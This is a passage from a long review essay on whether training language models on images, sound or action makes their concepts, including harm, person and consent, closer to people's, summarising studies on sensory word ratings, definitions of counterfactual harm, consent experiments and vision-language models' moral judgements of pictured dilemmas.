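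One reason for doubt is that developers train VLMs largely on descriptions of scenes and questions about them, the same kind of material used in the test. Qin and colleagues ruled out the simplest form of this worry, that the models had memorised the answers, by showing that most of the vision models did little better than chance when given the question without the description. But the models could have got better at this type of exercise without having seen the answers. The paired models also differed in other ways. Molmo, for example, had been trained to follow instructions, and the version of Qwen2 it was compared with had not.

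Better use of existing knowledge would still help people who rely on a model's concept of harm. A model may have learned that bleach is poisonous but fail to mention it when a user asks about cleaning a baby's bottle. Image training might narrow this action gap without changing the concept. However, Qin and colleagues tested only ordinary objects such as dogs and forks, and answering a yes-or-no question about a described scene is very different from making a decision with consequences.

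### Questions that anyone with a body can answer

For *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining an experience. One is whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, and another is which of four fruits has the roughest skin. A thousand of the questions are about sight, and 400 are about sound, touch, taste and smell. All are in words, so a text-only model can take the same test as its vision-trained counterpart.

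Four pairs allow a direct comparison. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Text-only model | Vision-trained partner | Change on sight | Change on the other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | +2.7 | +5.3 |
| Mistral-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | +4.5 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | +1.7 | +1.3 |

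The average gain over all the questions was 2.3 points, which Yang and colleagues describe as no clear advantage. The gain was somewhat larger for sight (2.7 points) than for the other senses (1.4), as expected if pictures are responsible, but the pairs vary too much for this difference to mean much. The result also depends on which language model the vision model is compared with. The smaller Qwen2-VL was trained to follow instructions, but the Qwen2-7B in the table was not. Compared with the version of Qwen2-7B that was, the vision model scored 5.9 points higher on sight and 3.6 points lower on the other senses.

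People got 85 per cent of the questions about sight right, and the best model got 61. On the other senses, people scored 88 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 92. It is more likely that the sight questions were harder for a model than that models trained on millions of pictures understand smell better than sight. Many of the sight questions involve rotating a shape in the mind, such as working out which way the opening of a 7 faces after a turn, while many questions about food and sound only require comparing familiar things. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them.

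Yang and colleagues also tested the models' internal representations. They checked whether a model placed each of 349 sensory adjectives nearer to a word with a similar meaning than to an opposite, for instance "small" nearer to "little" than to "big". BERT, a text-only model from 2018, had the best overall score, at 72 per cent. VisualBERT, built from BERT by adding pictures, scored 64 per cent. The caption-matching model CLIP did best on words about sight, at 75 per cent, but scored only 65 per cent on the other senses.

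This test probably measures spelling and word frequency more than perception. Many models put "unwrinkled" closer to "wrinkled" than to "smooth". Opposites also appear in the same sentences, since wet and dry towels both hang in the bathroom. Pictures didn't help with this problem in most of the matched pairs, although they ought to, because wet and dry towels look different.

The matched comparisons suggest that adding images to a trained language model barely changes its concepts of ordinary things but may help it use them. These comparisons leave out models trained on images and text together from the start, which have no text-only counterpart. Testing the effect of images on such models would mean training two large models from scratch on the same text, one with images and one without. That is expensive, and the companies with the money have little commercial reason to build the weaker,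 text-only version.

### When a picture gets in the way

Jiang and colleagues tested how a picture in the prompt, as opposed to training on pictures, affects five VLMs from 2023 to 2025. The models rated words for concreteness (from 1 to 5) and for imagery, or how easily a word evokes a mental image (from 1 to 7). The prompt included either no picture, a blank or random one, or a photograph that a search had returned for the word. The question was always about the word, not the photograph.

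A matching photograph from ImageNet reduced the overall error in concreteness ratings for four of the five models, but increased the error in imagery ratings for all five. Gemma 3's imagery error rose from 1.4 points to 2.0. The photographs raised the ratings, which often made them more accurate for words that deserve a high rating but less accurate for many that don't, especially abstract words. For example, Qwen2.5-VL rated "nature" at 3 with a blank picture, very close to the human average of 2.92, but at 5 with a photograph of nature.

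Fifty volunteers rated 500 of the words with either a blank picture or a photograph. The photographs raised their ratings too, but did not cause the widespread loss of accuracy seen in the models. A person who sees a forest beside the word "nature" can apparently remember that the word covers more than forests. Telling the models in the prompt that the image might be irrelevant removed some of their errors, mostly on words that are hard to picture, but made some ratings of concrete words worse.

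Even on concrete words, Qwen2.5-VL with a photograph had a slightly larger error than the text-only Qwen2.5. The photograph cut Qwen2.5-VL's error from 1.14 points to 0.82, compared with 0.77 for Qwen2.5.

### How far text goes by itself

If pictures add so little, text may already contain most of what a model would learn from them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different Xu) argue for this in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. It got 80 per cent right after one worked example and 89 per cent after 24. The researchers then used the distances between the model's internal representations of the descriptions to predict human judgements.

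On 999 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity, the text-only model's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that computes representations from nearby words. In a harder test, people looked at photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. The text-only model, working from descriptions, made the same choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for FastText and 33 per cent by chance. The group also tested 66 other language models and found that the better ones arranged concepts in increasingly similar ways. It concluded that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language, without grounding in the world.

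This finding mostly doesn't contradict the study of 4,442 words, which concluded that text alone doesn't teach a model enough about the senses and movement, because the two studies tested different things. A model needs only a broad idea of what kind of thing each item is to choose the odd one out among a lemon, a lime and a lorry, and text supplies that. But it needs a specific fact about lemons to say how strongly people experience them through smell. A model could be good at the first task and mediocre at the second, just as vision and language models agree about broad categories and disagree about finer detail.

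The title of Xu, Zhang and colleagues' paper also claims slightly more than the comparison supports. Llama 3 beat older text-only methods, which shows that better use of text brings a model closer to people. Pictures might still help, because the odd-one-out result of 52 per cent left plenty of room for improvement.

*Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) does compare the two sources of knowledge. The researchers trained a simple classifier on various models' internal representations for each of 278 attributes, such as "is dangerous" or "lays eggs", then tested each classifier on objects that were not used to train it. The scores combine how many of the right objects a classifier finds with how many wrong ones it includes, minus the score expected from guessing. The maximum is near 100.

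SigLIP, the best model trained on images and captions, scored 50.1, and Gemma, a fairly small text-only model, scored 49.8. Swin-V2, which learned from photographs without captions or labels, scored nearly as high, at 47.0. On a second set of attributes, which people had rated for 155 objects, the text-only models scored slightly higher than the others. Models therefore seem to learn much the same things about objects from pictures as from text, and training on both added almost nothing.

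However, a classifier trained to detect an attribute may have learned something else. Nearly everything that "tastes good" is food, and a model can recognise food by sight without having learned how it tastes. Oneata and colleagues found that all the models did better on attributes that coincide with a broad category such as food. Many of the labels also came from GPT-4o, which added attributes that the human volunteers had not mentioned. This increased the number of objects labelled "tastes good" from 28 to 335. GPT-4o agreed with nearly all the volunteers' labels, but relying on its labels may still favour language models.

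Brain scans could provide an independent check. Researchers record people's brain activity while they think about words, then test whether words that produce similar activity are also close together in a model. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anna Bavaresco and Raquel Fernández in which text-only models could match people's brain activity better than multimodal ones, and could also capture more of what people report about their experience of words. An earlier study by Bavaresco and others, described by Yang and colleagues, found large differences among VLMs, some of which matched brain activity better than models with a single modality. Training on pictures therefore doesn't guarantee a closer match. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also report a close match between their text-only representations and brain activity.

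Pictures are still useful, and they may matter most when a learner has little text. Xu, Peng and colleagues mention an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training data. Training on that much text exposes a model to far more remarks about lemons than a child hears. Jiang and colleagues cite experiments by Chengxu Zhuang and others in which pictures helped models learn word meanings from small amounts of data. This fits the suggestion by Huh and colleagues that a second modality may mainly reduce the amount of data a model needs.

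### Teaching the answers directly

Developers who want a model's judgements to match people's can train it directly on those judgements, without using images, sound or action. Yang and colleagues tried something close to this. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, additional text-only training on part of their own set of questions, with answers that people had checked. Its score rose from 51 to 76 per cent on questions about sight, and from 79 to 89 per cent on questions about the other senses. Its overall score rose by 21 points, about nine times the average gain from image training in the matched pairs.

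The model improved enough on the other senses to match people, but it still averaged 67 per cent on questions about rotating shapes, symbols and body parts, compared with 91 per cent for people. The same treatment did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models, so it does not reliably help.

It is also unclear what GPT-4o mini learned. The questions follow a limited number of patterns, and its score on questions about colour attributes rose from 57 to 100 per cent, while the human volunteers scored 66. Because it did so much better than the people it is supposed to resemble, it probably learned how the question-writers define hue and saturation. That knowledge is useful, but it differs from an ordinary person's concept of a colour such as burgundy.

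This weakness matters because the case for grounding was that a model which learned from the same things as people would also agree with them on questions nobody had asked. Training a model on people's answers makes it agree with them on the questions they were asked, but gives no particular reason to expect agreement on unfamiliar cases. A fair comparison would train one copy of a model on human ratings and another on pictures, then test both on words and scales that appeared in neither training set.

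### Sound, touch and movement

Most of this evidence concerns pictures, because developers have far more pictures than anything else to add. The best-known result on the other senses is about how much a model can do without them. In a 2024 study by Raja Marjieh and colleagues, GPT models judged how similar pairs of stimuli were in six areas: pitch, loudness, timbre, spoken consonants, colour and taste. The models had never heard or tasted anything, but their judgements correlated with people's in all six areas and recovered well-known patterns such as the colour wheel and the similarity between notes an octave apart. GPT-4, which the researchers took to have trained on images as well as text, showed no improvement specific to colour.

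Sound may nevertheless be what models learn least well from text. On the hearing scale of the Lancaster Norms, GPT-4 was 1.1 standard deviations below the human benchmark, but it fell short by no more than 0.4 on any other scale for the senses or movement. Oneata and colleagues found that "sound" was the hardest human-rated attribute to recover from most of their models, whether these had learned from text or pictures. Physicists and musicians have written a great deal about pitch, but people rarely describe everyday sounds in writing, such as a drawer closing.

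Training on recordings would be the obvious remedy. Testing this would require training one copy of a language model on recordings and another on transcripts or descriptions of the same recordings, then asking both to rate how strongly words relate to hearing. If only the copy trained on recordings moved closer to people, and mainly on hearing, the sound itself would explain the improvement. The matched pairs that Roy, Qin and Yang and their colleagues tested can't answer this, because the two models in each pair differ in image training. Agreement between a language model and an audio model doesn't answer it either, because it doesn't compare either model with people.

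Research on touch is at a similar stage. Yang and colleagues mention several projects from 2024 that connected touch-sensor data to language and vision models, and say this improved how the models relate the senses. They put their own questions about touch only to models without such sensors. The best of those models already beat people on the questions about sound, touch, taste and smell taken together, so testing whether touch data helps would need harder questions or, better, real objects.

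The case for needing more than text is strongest for movement. The OpenAI models were weakest in this area, and pictures seem a poor substitute for movement, since a photograph of someone wringing out a cloth doesn't show how hard to twist. Xu, Peng and colleagues describe robot models such as RT-2 as a promising next step but did not test one, and the other comparisons with human judgements also tested nothing beyond vision. These studies therefore don't show whether training on action makes a model's concept of "twist" or "grasp" more like a person's.

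Robot models would suit a controlled test because developers often build them from a VLM, so the version before robot training is available for comparison. Both versions could rate the 4,442 words on the five movement scales. Because any further training can disrupt a model's language ability, a third copy should receive an equal amount of training on something else, such as written descriptions of the same robot tasks. If grounding in action helps, training a model to control a robot arm should improve its ratings for the hand and arm but do little for its ratings for the foot and leg.

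A poor result from robot models would not settle whether learning from action makes concepts more human-like, because many of the recordings these models copy contain no measure of force. A person's concept of "heavy" comes partly from experiences such as having aching arms or dropping a suitcase on a foot. A model could learn from recordings without force data to lift a full kettle more slowly than an empty one and still have no information about effort or pain, which are a large part of what people have in mind when they call something heavy.

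## What fixes the concepts of harm, person and consent

Whether something counts as harm, a person or consent can depend on facts that aren't present in the scene. Whether an operation harmed a patient depends on what would have happened without it, and whether she consented can depend on what the surgeon told her a week earlier. Training on images, sound and action should help most with what a bystander could see, hear or feel, so its benefit for each concept depends on how much of the concept that covers.

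### Harm

The most widely accepted definition of harm is a comparison: an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. For an action *a* that led to an outcome *y*,

harm = Σ P(*y′* | *a*, *y*) × max{0, U(*y′*) − U(*y*)}

Here *y′* is an outcome that might have followed from a default action, such as leaving the patient untreated, and U is how good an outcome is for her. The formula averages over these outcomes, counting only those in which she would have done better.

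Richens and colleagues illustrate the concept of harm with a disease that kills half the people who catch it. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. If doctors give either treatment to 100 patients, about 80 will survive. But Treatment 1 saves 30 people who would have died and harms nobody, while Treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have recovered untreated. With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, the expected harm per patient is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

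Survival figures can't distinguish these treatments. Film from the wards might show that a drug killed a patient, but not whether she would have died anyway, because nobody can watch the same patient both with and without the drug. Working that out requires knowing how the disease and the drug act.

A surgeon can injure a patient without harming her. Suppose a woman has appendicitis that would kill her, and a surgeon opens her abdomen and removes the appendix. On a scale from 0 for death to 1 for never having been ill, her outcome is worth 0.9, because she recovers fully but has a scar. Without the operation it would have been 0, so the harm under the formula is 0. If a mugger makes the same cut in a healthy woman, who recovers with the same scar, her outcome would otherwise have been 1, so the harm is 0.1. A close-up of the blade would show the same injury both times. A wider shot would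 help by showing an operating theatre or an alley, but the setting would not distinguish this surgeon from one who operates on healthy patients for money.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) argues that the simple comparison fails when something else was about to cause the same damage. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the comparison implies the heart attack did him no harm.

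Richens and colleagues' own definition of harm requires that the outcome be worse for the person than some default level of wellbeing, and that the action caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they ask what would have happened without the action while holding certain other facts as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him. They use a more elaborate version of their formula for such cases.

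The causal definition can lead to a different conclusion about the appendix. If we remove the cut but still assume that the appendix never burst, the woman is healthy and has no scar, so the cut caused a scar rather than perfect health. If the default is perfect health, the surgeon harmed her, although Beckers and colleagues would not call it *strict* harm, because without the cut she would actually have died. If the default is what someone with untreated appendicitis can expect, the surgeon didn't harm her.

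The two groups also disagree about bad luck. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her illness. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed her. But the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm if the default action is to follow the guidelines, as the doctor did. Richens and colleagues reply that the causal definition counts some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple cases.

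Both definitions need a default, and the scene alone doesn't supply one. Beckers and colleagues argue that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one, even though the two scenes could look identical. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about harm. For example, when a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain, people may disagree about whether this harmed the patient, because they compare the patient's death with different defaults.

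Custom also affects judgements of fault. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) describes an experiment by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger in which people rated the negligence of someone who had skipped a precaution and caused an accident. On a 21-point scale, the ratings were about 5 points higher if 90 per cent of others took the precaution than if 10 per cent did. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made a difference of only about 1 point, which could have been due to chance. One film of the accident wouldn't show how common the precaution is, but thousands of films of people at work might. Video can therefore teach a model about custom if the people who upload it behave like everyone else.

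What people see as harm needn't match either definition. According to the theory of dyadic morality, which the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray set out in 2018, people perceive harm when an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable patient (the one acted on). The better a case fits this template, the more harmful it seems. A man kicking a puppy fits it well, but a company that lets a chemical seep into a river for thirty years fits it badly, because many people each made a small decision and the victims may not know they were harmed. Pictures and sound should help a model recognise harm to the puppy, since they include the kick and the yelp. A model that learned about harm mainly from such scenes might be slow to recognise it in the river case.

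### Person

Schein and Gray's template requires an agent who can intend things and a patient who can suffer, so anyone who applies it needs some idea of who has a mind. "Person" can refer to a human shape, a mind, or moral or legal standing, which means having interests that count or rights that a court will enforce. A camera is good at detecting human shapes, but a shop mannequin has that shape without a mind or any standing, and a company has legal standing and can sue although it has no body.

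In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. The answers varied along two main dimensions, which the researchers called experience (capacities such as hunger, fear and pain) and agency (capacities such as self-control and planning). People rated the baby high on experience and low on agency, and God the other way round. They gave the robot some agency but very little experience. People were more reluctant to hurt characters with more experience, and thought that characters with more agency deserved more punishment for doing wrong.

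People judge minds largely from appearance and movement, and both can mislead them. In a 1944 short film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, two triangles and a circle move around a box, and most viewers describe a bully and its victims. A model trained on human descriptions of such films would learn to describe them the same way. Its descriptions would match human perception well, but they would be poor evidence of who can suffer.

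Failing to recognise a mind is usually a worse mistake than seeing one that isn't there. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman whom doctors had diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis. She lay still, which is all an ordinary camera would have recorded, but a brain scanner recorded activity like that of healthy volunteers given the same instruction. So an extra sensor can correct a judgement about who has a mind, but only if it measures something connected with the mind and someone knows what a positive result looks like.

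Sensors cannot detect whether something has the standing of a person. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person. For centuries, laws in many countries treated enslaved people as property, although the owners could see and hear that they were human beings in pain. Seeing and hearing more would not have changed those laws, and a model trained on the owners' writing would have learned the owners' concept of a person.

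### Consent

On the usual philosophical account, people consent only if they agree freely, know what they are agreeing to, and are competent to decide. A threat undermines freedom, a lie undermines knowledge, and advanced dementia can undermine competence. Many theorists also require people to communicate their consent, for instance by saying yes or signing a form, though some think consent is a state of mind that people can have without expressing it.

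Communication is the easiest of these conditions to record, because it consists of words and gestures. Incompetence may show in confused speech. A threat may be visible, such as a pointed gun, or it may have been made earlier in a letter. Knowledge is the hardest to observe, because it depends on whether the person's beliefs are true.

Roseanna Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (2020) uses a pair of stories about Sophia, who is about to have an operation on her left ankle. The surgeon offers to fix a bunion on her right foot at the same time. She wants this only if her insurance will pay, and it won't. In one story, the surgeon tells her the truth and she refuses, but the surgeon fixes the bunion anyway while she is unconscious. In the other, the surgeon lies about the insurance, she agrees, and the surgeon fixes the bunion. Suppose a third patient, whose insurance will pay, agrees to the same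 procedure. Films of the three operations could look identical.

A microphone in the consulting room would record Sophia's refusal, but the conversation would be the same, word for word, whether the patient had been lied to or told the truth. The two cases differ only in the patient's insurance policy. A system checking for informed consent would therefore get more useful information from that document than from another camera.

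### When the agreement rests on a lie

Legal theorists generally hold that a lie about something important to the decision makes consent invalid. Sommers found that most Americans disagree. Her volunteers read stories in which someone agrees to something only because of a deliberate lie, then rated how far the person had consented, from 0 to 100. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men but agrees to sleep with Frank after he lies and says he isn't married. Many theorists would answer 0. The average answer was 77, and only 4 of the 100 volunteers answered 0. The volunteers still thought Frank had acted badly, rating his behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness.

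The average was 67 for a patient whose surgeon lied about insurance cover, 73 for homebuyers whose seller lied about termites, and 82 for a man who let the police in after they lied about what they were looking for. Sommers repeated five of the stories with a nationally representative sample, and most people again saw consent in each.

Sommers tested whether the volunteers took "consent" to mean only that someone said yes, using two stories in which Ann agrees to sleep with Kevin. In one, Kevin lies about being married, and in the other, he threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret of hers. Other volunteers had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong, but the average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat, even though Ann agrees in both stories. Sophia's case also suggests that people give moral weight to an agreement based on a lie. Volunteers rated her consent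 at 42 when she had agreed because of the lie and 8 when she had refused, and they thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating in the first case.

People do think that some lies defeat consent. In another of Sommers's experiments, which Arbel describes, a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. The shop assistant lies either about what the item is, saying that a camera is a bicycle, or about whether the purchase earns points. The volunteers knew that the points mattered more to the customer, but they still saw more consent when the lie was about the points.

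Arbel gave this story to eight language models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models played the parts of 202 invented people and answered on the same 1-to-7 scale.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Lie about the item | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered: people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered: models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Whether there was consent: people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
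| Whether there was consent: models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Seven of the eight models, like people, rated consent higher after the lie about the points. Arbel takes this as evidence that they have learned how ordinary people reason, because legal texts would suggest the opposite. But the models rated consent much lower than people did in both cases. People's average rating was above the scale's midpoint of 4, on the "consent" side, after the lie about the points and below it after the other lie, while the models' ratings were far below it after both. Arbel suggests that safety training may have made the models strict about consent, though the experiment can't confirm this.

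Why people distinguish between the lies is still unclear. One idea is that a lie defeats consent when it concerns the essence of what someone agrees to, but "essence" is hard to define without assuming the answer. To avoid this problem, Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, tried two tests based on how people describe actions. The test using the word "by" predicted their judgements of consent, but the test of what someone is "basically doing" did not. If how people describe an action determines whether they see consent, a model could learn a good deal about this concept from language.

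### What comes to mind

These experiments gave people and models a story and a question. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave models only a word. It asked 21 models for four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and associated words. For each category, the researchers then correlated its share of the models' answers to each noun with its share of people's answers to the same noun in an earlier study.

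The highest average correlation was 0.37, for Llama 3.1 70B, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models listed too many associated words and too few feelings. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models' answers resembled one another's more than they resembled people's.

Translation could explain part of the gap, because the people in the earlier study answered in German and the models worked in English. But a second experiment, with different words and categories, gave a similar result. The models' best correlation with people on its 236 abstract words was 0.36, compared with about 0.91 between groups of people. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, which seems too strong. The models did better on concrete words, but their best correlation there was only 0.53, so they seem to imitate people poorly on this task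 for both kinds of word.

The models did much better when the researchers named the dimension. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how strongly 751 nouns relate to things like colour, emotion and morality, its ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's. The paper's main text gives the human ceiling as 0.89, but its appendix, which includes a calculation for each of the 14 scales, gives 0.78. If the appendix is right, the best models already rate words about as well as people do. The models did worst on movement, as did those in Xu and colleagues' study of 4,442 words.

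Chlapanis and colleagues also examined two Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into simpler features. They found features that tracked human ratings of emotion, social life and the senses. When they strengthened a feature linked to social life, the share of social properties in the model's answers rose by 15 percentage points. The models therefore contain much of the relevant knowledge but make little use of it unprompted, which is closer to an action gap than a missing concept. This could still matter in practice, because a model that can classify humiliation as harm but doesn't take it into account when planning how to discipline an employee may recommend doing it in front of the whole office.

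### What the models that accept images add

Fifteen of the 21 models accept images: the Claude, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen3-VL models and GPT-5.4. The other six, from the Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, take only text. On the 293 nouns, the fifteen were less close to people than the text-only models, averaging 0.27 against 0.31, though they should have been closer if pictures helped with abstract words. The two best models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B, were text-only.

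The Qwen family offers a fairer comparison, because its vision-language models have text-only counterparts of the same size.

| Correlation with people | Qwen3 8B (text-only) | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3 4B (text-only) | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, 293 nouns | 0.373 | 0.273 | 0.314 | 0.295 |
| Listing properties, 236 words | 0.317 | 0.224 | 0.218 | 0.186 |
| Rating 751 nouns | 0.703 | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.457 |

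The text-only model was closer to people in all six comparisons. As with other matched pairs, differences in the rest of the training could explain this, but the result doesn't support the idea that learning from pictures makes a model's abstract concepts more human-like. None of the models received a picture in these tests, so the results don't show whether a photograph would help a model judge a particular case. The companies have since replaced several of these models, but larger models did no better than smaller ones, so there is little reason to expect that the newer ones list properties more as people do.

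### The case for grounding in feelings and company

Supporters of grounding can reply that pictures are the wrong kind of experience for these words. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) reviews theories in which people understand a concept by partly reactivating the experiences that go with it. For abstract concepts, these include emotions, sensations inside the body, interactions with other people, and the experience of one's own thinking. According to one theory, the concept of truth is built from the feeling that what we imagine matches what we see, as when someone hears that there is a cup on the table, imagines it, and then looks and sees it there.

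A concept of consent might likewise draw on what it is like to want something, feel cornered, or give in just to end an argument. A camera doesn't record these feelings, and a robot arm that copies human movements doesn't have them. If so, it would be unsurprising that models with image training list too few feelings. They would need a different kind of grounding, which nobody yet knows how to provide.

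People who can't feel pain offer a partial test of whether understanding pain requires feeling it, much as blind people do for colour. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied twelve patients born unable to feel pain. The patients rated the pain in verbally described situations much as other people did, and recognised pain in faces about as well. But they gave lower and more variable ratings to videos of accidents in which the victim didn't grimace or cry out. They had learned most of what they needed to judge pain from language and other people's reactions. First-hand experience seems to have mattered when those cues were missing, which is also when a care robot would most need to notice that it was hurting someone.

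The results of Chlapanis and colleagues only partly fit this account. Even the smallest models rated words for emotion and social life fairly well, with correlations of at least 0.58, so models evidently learn from text which words go with which feelings. Models may leave feelings out of their lists because they have none, or because developers train them to answer like a reference book. Running the same test on models before and after that training would help distinguish these explanations.

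Friedrich and colleagues report that the most widely accepted view is now a hybrid one, in which people represent concepts both in ways tied to the senses and in ways that are not, and rely on one or the other depending on the task. If that is right, a model could match people on the parts of consent they learn through language, such as the rules about who may sign a consent form for a child, but miss the parts they learn from experiences such as being pushed around.

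### Whose concept a model should match

So far "people" has meant an average over whoever took part in a study. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) compared 2.6 billion sketches of common concepts from 236 countries and territories. People drew the same concept in several distinct ways, and the drawings showed cultural differences that representations of words had obscured. The variation was greatest for concepts that involve touching or handling things. Similarities between cultures based on the sketches matched established measures of cultural distance 45 per cent more closely than similarities based on text.

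Pictures can preserve differences that a shared word hides, which is a point in their favour. These differences also make "closer to human concepts" ambiguous, because a model could move closer to one group's concept of a house while moving away from another's. But the sketches don't show how much people disagree about which cases count. Two people can draw very different houses and still agree on whether any given building is one. Consent is also hard to draw, and the study covered common, drawable things.

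People disagree about which cases count as consent. In one of Sommers's stories, a man lies about having HIV, and the woman who sleeps with him catches it. The average consent rating was 49 out of 100, but the standard deviation was 42, which on this scale means that many answers were near 0 or 100. A model that answered 49 would therefore match the average but be close to few people's answers.

In many of these cases the majority's concept of consent conflicts with the law's, so developers cannot match both. Arbel's eight models were stricter about consent than ordinary people, and so closer to the legal theorists. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developers wanted. Sommers warns that a survey shows what people think consent is, not what the law should say. When she asked volunteers to vote as jurors on whether the surgeon who had lied to Sophia had committed battery, 60 per cent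 said yes and 40 per cent said no.

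## Whether models judge a scene alike when it is shown and when it is described

Whichever group's concept of harm or consent developers choose, the model must apply it to camera footage as well as text. A home robot may have learned from text that an adult's pills can kill a toddler, but it will see the toddler through a camera. If the model has one concept of harm, it should judge the same facts the same way whether they are shown or described. This is hard to test because a picture and a description rarely convey exactly the same facts, and vision and language models agree only broadly even about ordinary objects.

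### One dilemma in three forms

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, avoided this by generating 84,240 dilemmas of their own. (This is a different Yang from the one whose group asked models about frying fish.) Their program, the Moral Dilemma Simulation, fills in a written template and draws the matching scene in the style of a simple video game. The dilemmas include lifeboats, vaccines, hiring and the trolley problem, in which someone can save people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing others. The program can change one detail at a time, such as how many people would die or whether the person deciding would benefit.

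Six vision-language models answered yes or no under three conditions. In the text condition, they read the dilemma. In the image condition, they received only a picture with the dilemma printed in it. In the caption condition, each model first described the picture and copied its text, then answered from those notes without the picture.

The caption condition is meant to separate the effect of visual processing from the effect of details that a picture adds to the bare text, such as the background and the characters' appearance. If those details sway a model even in words, its verdicts should already change between text and caption. If the verdicts change only between caption and image, the researchers attribute the change to visual processing, because the model's caption should contain roughly what the picture does.

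One experiment varied only the numbers of people saved and sacrificed, from one saved and ten sacrificed to ten saved and one sacrificed. In the text and caption conditions, most models became more willing to act as the ratio of saved to sacrificed rose. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B chose to act with a probability of about 0.1 at the worst ratio and 0.6 at the best. With pictures, its probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model also responded much less to the numbers when it received pictures, while the 32-billion-parameter version was more consistent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responded about as strongly to the numbers with pictures as without them.

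LLaVA 1.6 34B, an open research model, almost always chose not to act when it received the dilemma as text and almost always chose to act when it received the picture. The numbers had little effect on its choices in any condition.

Another experiment measured how particular features of a dilemma affected whether the model acted. Negative figures below mean the feature made action less likely, and positive figures mean more likely.

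| Model and feature | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B: harming someone as a means of saving others | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini: the same | no clear effect | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B: the person deciding benefits | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

These figures are changes in log odds. When Llama read that a plan used someone as a means, its odds of acting fell by about a third, but with a picture they rose by about 6 per cent. Part of this change also appeared in the caption condition, so extra detail explains some of it.

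In text, the models also favoured humans over animals, the young over the old and civilians over criminals, but with pictures most of these preferences shrank towards zero. Some of that loss might be welcome, since the models had also favoured women over men, but a weaker preference for saving humans over animals is harder to welcome.

A third result seems to contradict this. In trolley problems that varied several features at once, the characters' traits accounted for 58 per cent of the influences on Qwen3-VL 8B's decisions with captions and 95 per cent with pictures. But these are shares of a total, so the traits' share rises if the number of lives at stake stops mattering, even if the traits have little effect. Combinations of traits also mattered more in pictures, which an average for each separate trait would miss.

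### Cartoons, printed words and the value of numbers

The pictures contain the full wording of the dilemma, so in the image condition the model has to read its question from a picture and also sees a drawing that might alter its verdict. A picture of the same words on a blank background would separate the two effects, but none of the three conditions includes one.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the models could read the words in the pictures, and report that every model copied them out with more than 95 per cent accuracy. That is true for the dilemmas about numbers, but for the trolley problems with several features their appendix gives 84 per cent for Llama and 67 per cent for GPT-4o mini, counting refusals as failures. Even a model that can copy a sentence on request may give it little weight when it has to answer yes or no immediately.

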